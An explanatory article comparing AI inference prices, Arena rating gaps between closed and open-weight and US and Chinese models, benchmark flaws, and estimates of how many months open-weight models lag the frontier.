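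In November 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20. By October 2024, a million tokens from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost $0.07, and that model did at least as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. From this comparison, Stanford HAI concluded in its 2025 report that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, defined as a score of 64.8% on MMLU, had fallen more than 280-fold.

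Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a web summary of the chapter, gives the period as "approximately 18 months", but the two dates are 23 months apart. Over 23 months, a 286-fold fall works out at about 19-fold a year, which is still very fast but less than half the rate of about 43-fold a year that 18 months would imply.

Developers charge separately for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). These prices are averages of the two, with input given three times the weight of output.

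Cheaper chips explain little of the change. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of hardware with a given performance falls by 30% a year, which would have only halved the price over 23 months. Smaller models probably mattered more, because they need less computation per token. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed that score with 3.8 billion.

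The price fell even faster on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Using a model that scored above 50% cost $15 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, a 125-fold fall in seven months. Projecting that pace forward would be a mistake, because it implies a fall of almost 4,000-fold over a full year, while Epoch AI's estimates for different tasks range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

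All these figures also rely on test scores, which don't fully describe what a model can do. A small model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU may be worse at other tasks, and some models were trained on test questions, which inflates their scores.

### The best models and long tasks

Customers who wanted the best model in early 2025 paid far more than $0.07. In February, according to Stanford HAI, a million output tokens cost $60 from OpenAI's o1, $15 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $2.19 from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly six times cheaper than o1 and 30 times faster. But o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, so buyers were paying for a level of ability that had not been on sale a year earlier.

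The bill also depends on how many tokens a task needs:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

Models like o1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, can use far more tokens. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If tokens cost $1 per million, $1,000 would buy a billion of them.

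Cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The discount is much smaller near the frontier, where Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model of September 2026 three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has little reason to understate the savings.

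Training costs nonetheless "remain out of reach for academia and most small players", as Russell Wald of the AI Index steering committee said in Fortune (2025). But cheap inference helps small firms that build products on other companies' models, and those with modest needs can avoid the big developers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier.

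### The gaps in the 2025 report

HAI's best-known figures on competition come from the Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. On such a scale, if one model scores *d* points more than another, its expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

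Stanford HAI reported that the best closed model scored 8.0% higher than the best open-weight one in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher by February 2025. The American lead over China shrank from 9.26% to 1.70% in the same period.

In February 2025, both findings came from the same two scores. Google's best model had 1,385 points, and DeepSeek's, which was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one, had 1,362. The 23-point gap implies that users would prefer Google's answer about 53% of the time. The 8% gap a year earlier was roughly 90 points, which implies a win rate of about 63%.

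Results on fixed tests also showed China catching up. This table gives the American lead in percentage points.

| Test | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Some of this narrowing was bound to happen because the leaders had little room left to improve on some tests, with the top MMLU score already at 92.3%. The gap stayed widest on MMMU, where the best model scored 78.2%. But DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in HAI's chart for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although the chart leaves out the full version of o1.

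The United States kept a clear lead in notable models. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 40 from the US, 15 from China and 3 from Europe.

HAI also described the frontier as "increasingly crowded", because the gap between the first and tenth models on the Arena had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4%. But the top ten models in January 2025 came from only four companies. Google and OpenAI made eight of them, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and StepFun made one each.

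### Why the 2026 report gives different figures

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) published a new series for both gaps.

| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
| US over China | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
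| US over China | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

The two editions give different results for February 2025. The 2025 report has Google ahead of DeepSeek by 23 points, while the 2026 report has OpenAI's o1 ahead by 5. DeepSeek's best score for that month is 1,362 in one edition and 1,400 in the other. "Style control" may explain the difference. It adjusts for features such as length and layout, which can win votes whatever the content of an answer. According to the notes to the 2026 charts, HAI exported those scores in March 2026 with style control switched on. The 2025 charts carry no such note.

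The 1.7% open-weight gap in the 2025 report therefore can't be compared with the 3.4% gap in the 2026 report to show that the gap doubled. The 2026 series is internally consistent and shows the gap almost closing in August 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open-weight model, and then reopening.

HAI's wording is less consistent. It says the open-weight gap, at 49 points, had "reopened", but the gap between the US and China, at 39 points, had "effectively closed". In its summary, quoted by Fortune (2026), HAI went further and wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". By HAI's own figures, China was much closer than in 2023, but the US lead had grown from 5 points in early 2025 to 39 thirteen months later.

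The best Chinese model was also no longer open. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464, ten points more than the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.

Competition was tighter at the top. The leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026, so the highest-rated of the four would be expected to beat the lowest-rated only 53% of the time. All four companies are American and their leading models are closed. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes open ones as in "perpetual catch-up".

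### What an Arena score can and cannot show

Percentages describe these gaps poorly because the Arena scale has no true zero, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the expected win rates would stay the same, but the 3.4% gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 would become 2.0%. Stanford HAI gives that gap as 3.4% in its text and 3.3% in its highlights. Dividing the 49-point difference by the lower score gives 3.4%, and dividing it by the higher score gives 3.3%.

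Readers can easily mistake such a percentage for a difference in ability. Scientific American reported that the top model "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth in early 2024. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not mean the model was 12% better at anything. Win rates are clearer but also limited, because a user with a simple question may like two answers equally well even if only one of the models could have handled a hard problem.

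Parli's complaint that AI companies were "grading their own homework" applies most clearly to the fixed tests. Stanford HAI accepts the scores companies report as accurate, but notes that academic researchers' MMLU results have sometimes differed from the published ones by as much as five percentage points. That discrepancy is far larger than the 0.3-point gap between the US and China on the same test. Parli also told Tech Brew that debate was growing over whether benchmarks were the best way to measure human intellect.

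Some benchmarks also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found rates from 2% on one test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HAI's chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real errors among the 50 most suspicious items. If it means that here, the share of invalid questions across a whole test could be much lower.

Members of the public do the grading on the Arena, which partly addresses Parli's objection, but companies can still influence the result. According to HAI's summary of a study by Singh and colleagues (2025), developers may be able to try out or swap versions of a model outside the public record. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring version would on average appear about 15 points better than it is.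 That would be almost a third of the 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers do not have equal access to Arena data, and that training on more of it improves a model's results on tests derived from the Arena. A high score may therefore partly reflect training to suit Arena users' preferences. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to raise its leaderboard rankings, which the company disputed. These problems make a gap of 10 or 20 points hard to interpret, though they do not show that the leading models are weak.

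### How many months behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead measures the gap in time. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag depends on the date of measurement because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

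Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two other Chinese models and reports a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

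*How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests with private questions.

| What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
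| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private test results may arise because some open-weight developers train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, or because the private tests cover harder skills. Either way, a single figure such as "three months behind" is too optimistic for some uses.

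A lag of a few months can also matter a good deal when models improve this fast. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. By the same estimate, open-weight models are improving faster, since the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

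All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but, according to Epoch AI's data, did not release it until 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out between those dates and nearly matched o1 on the Arena, when OpenAI already had a stronger model. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, but if the leaders keep theirs private for longer, public scores understate their advantage.

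### Parli's forecast about DeepSeek

In the same interview with Tech Brew, Parli predicted that the stir around DeepSeek would spur the growth of open-weight models over the following year. The number of strong releases did grow. Interconnects compares 2025 to the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal life. A timeline of key open-weight models in a lecture by Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists four for 2024 and six for 2025, five of them after DeepSeek-R1. It is harder to say how much of this growth DeepSeek caused, since Alibaba and others were already releasing open-weight models.

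Parli forecast growth in open-weight models but did not predict that they would overtake closed ones, and by the AI Index's measure they fell further behind over that year. The biggest change was in where they came from. Before DeepSeek-V3, Lambert's timeline lists four models from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and one from DeepSeek. From DeepSeek-R1 to August 2026, it lists ten models, nine of them Chinese and the other OpenAI's gpt-oss.

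Amazon has since released Ergo, the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure. On 3 December 2026 it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
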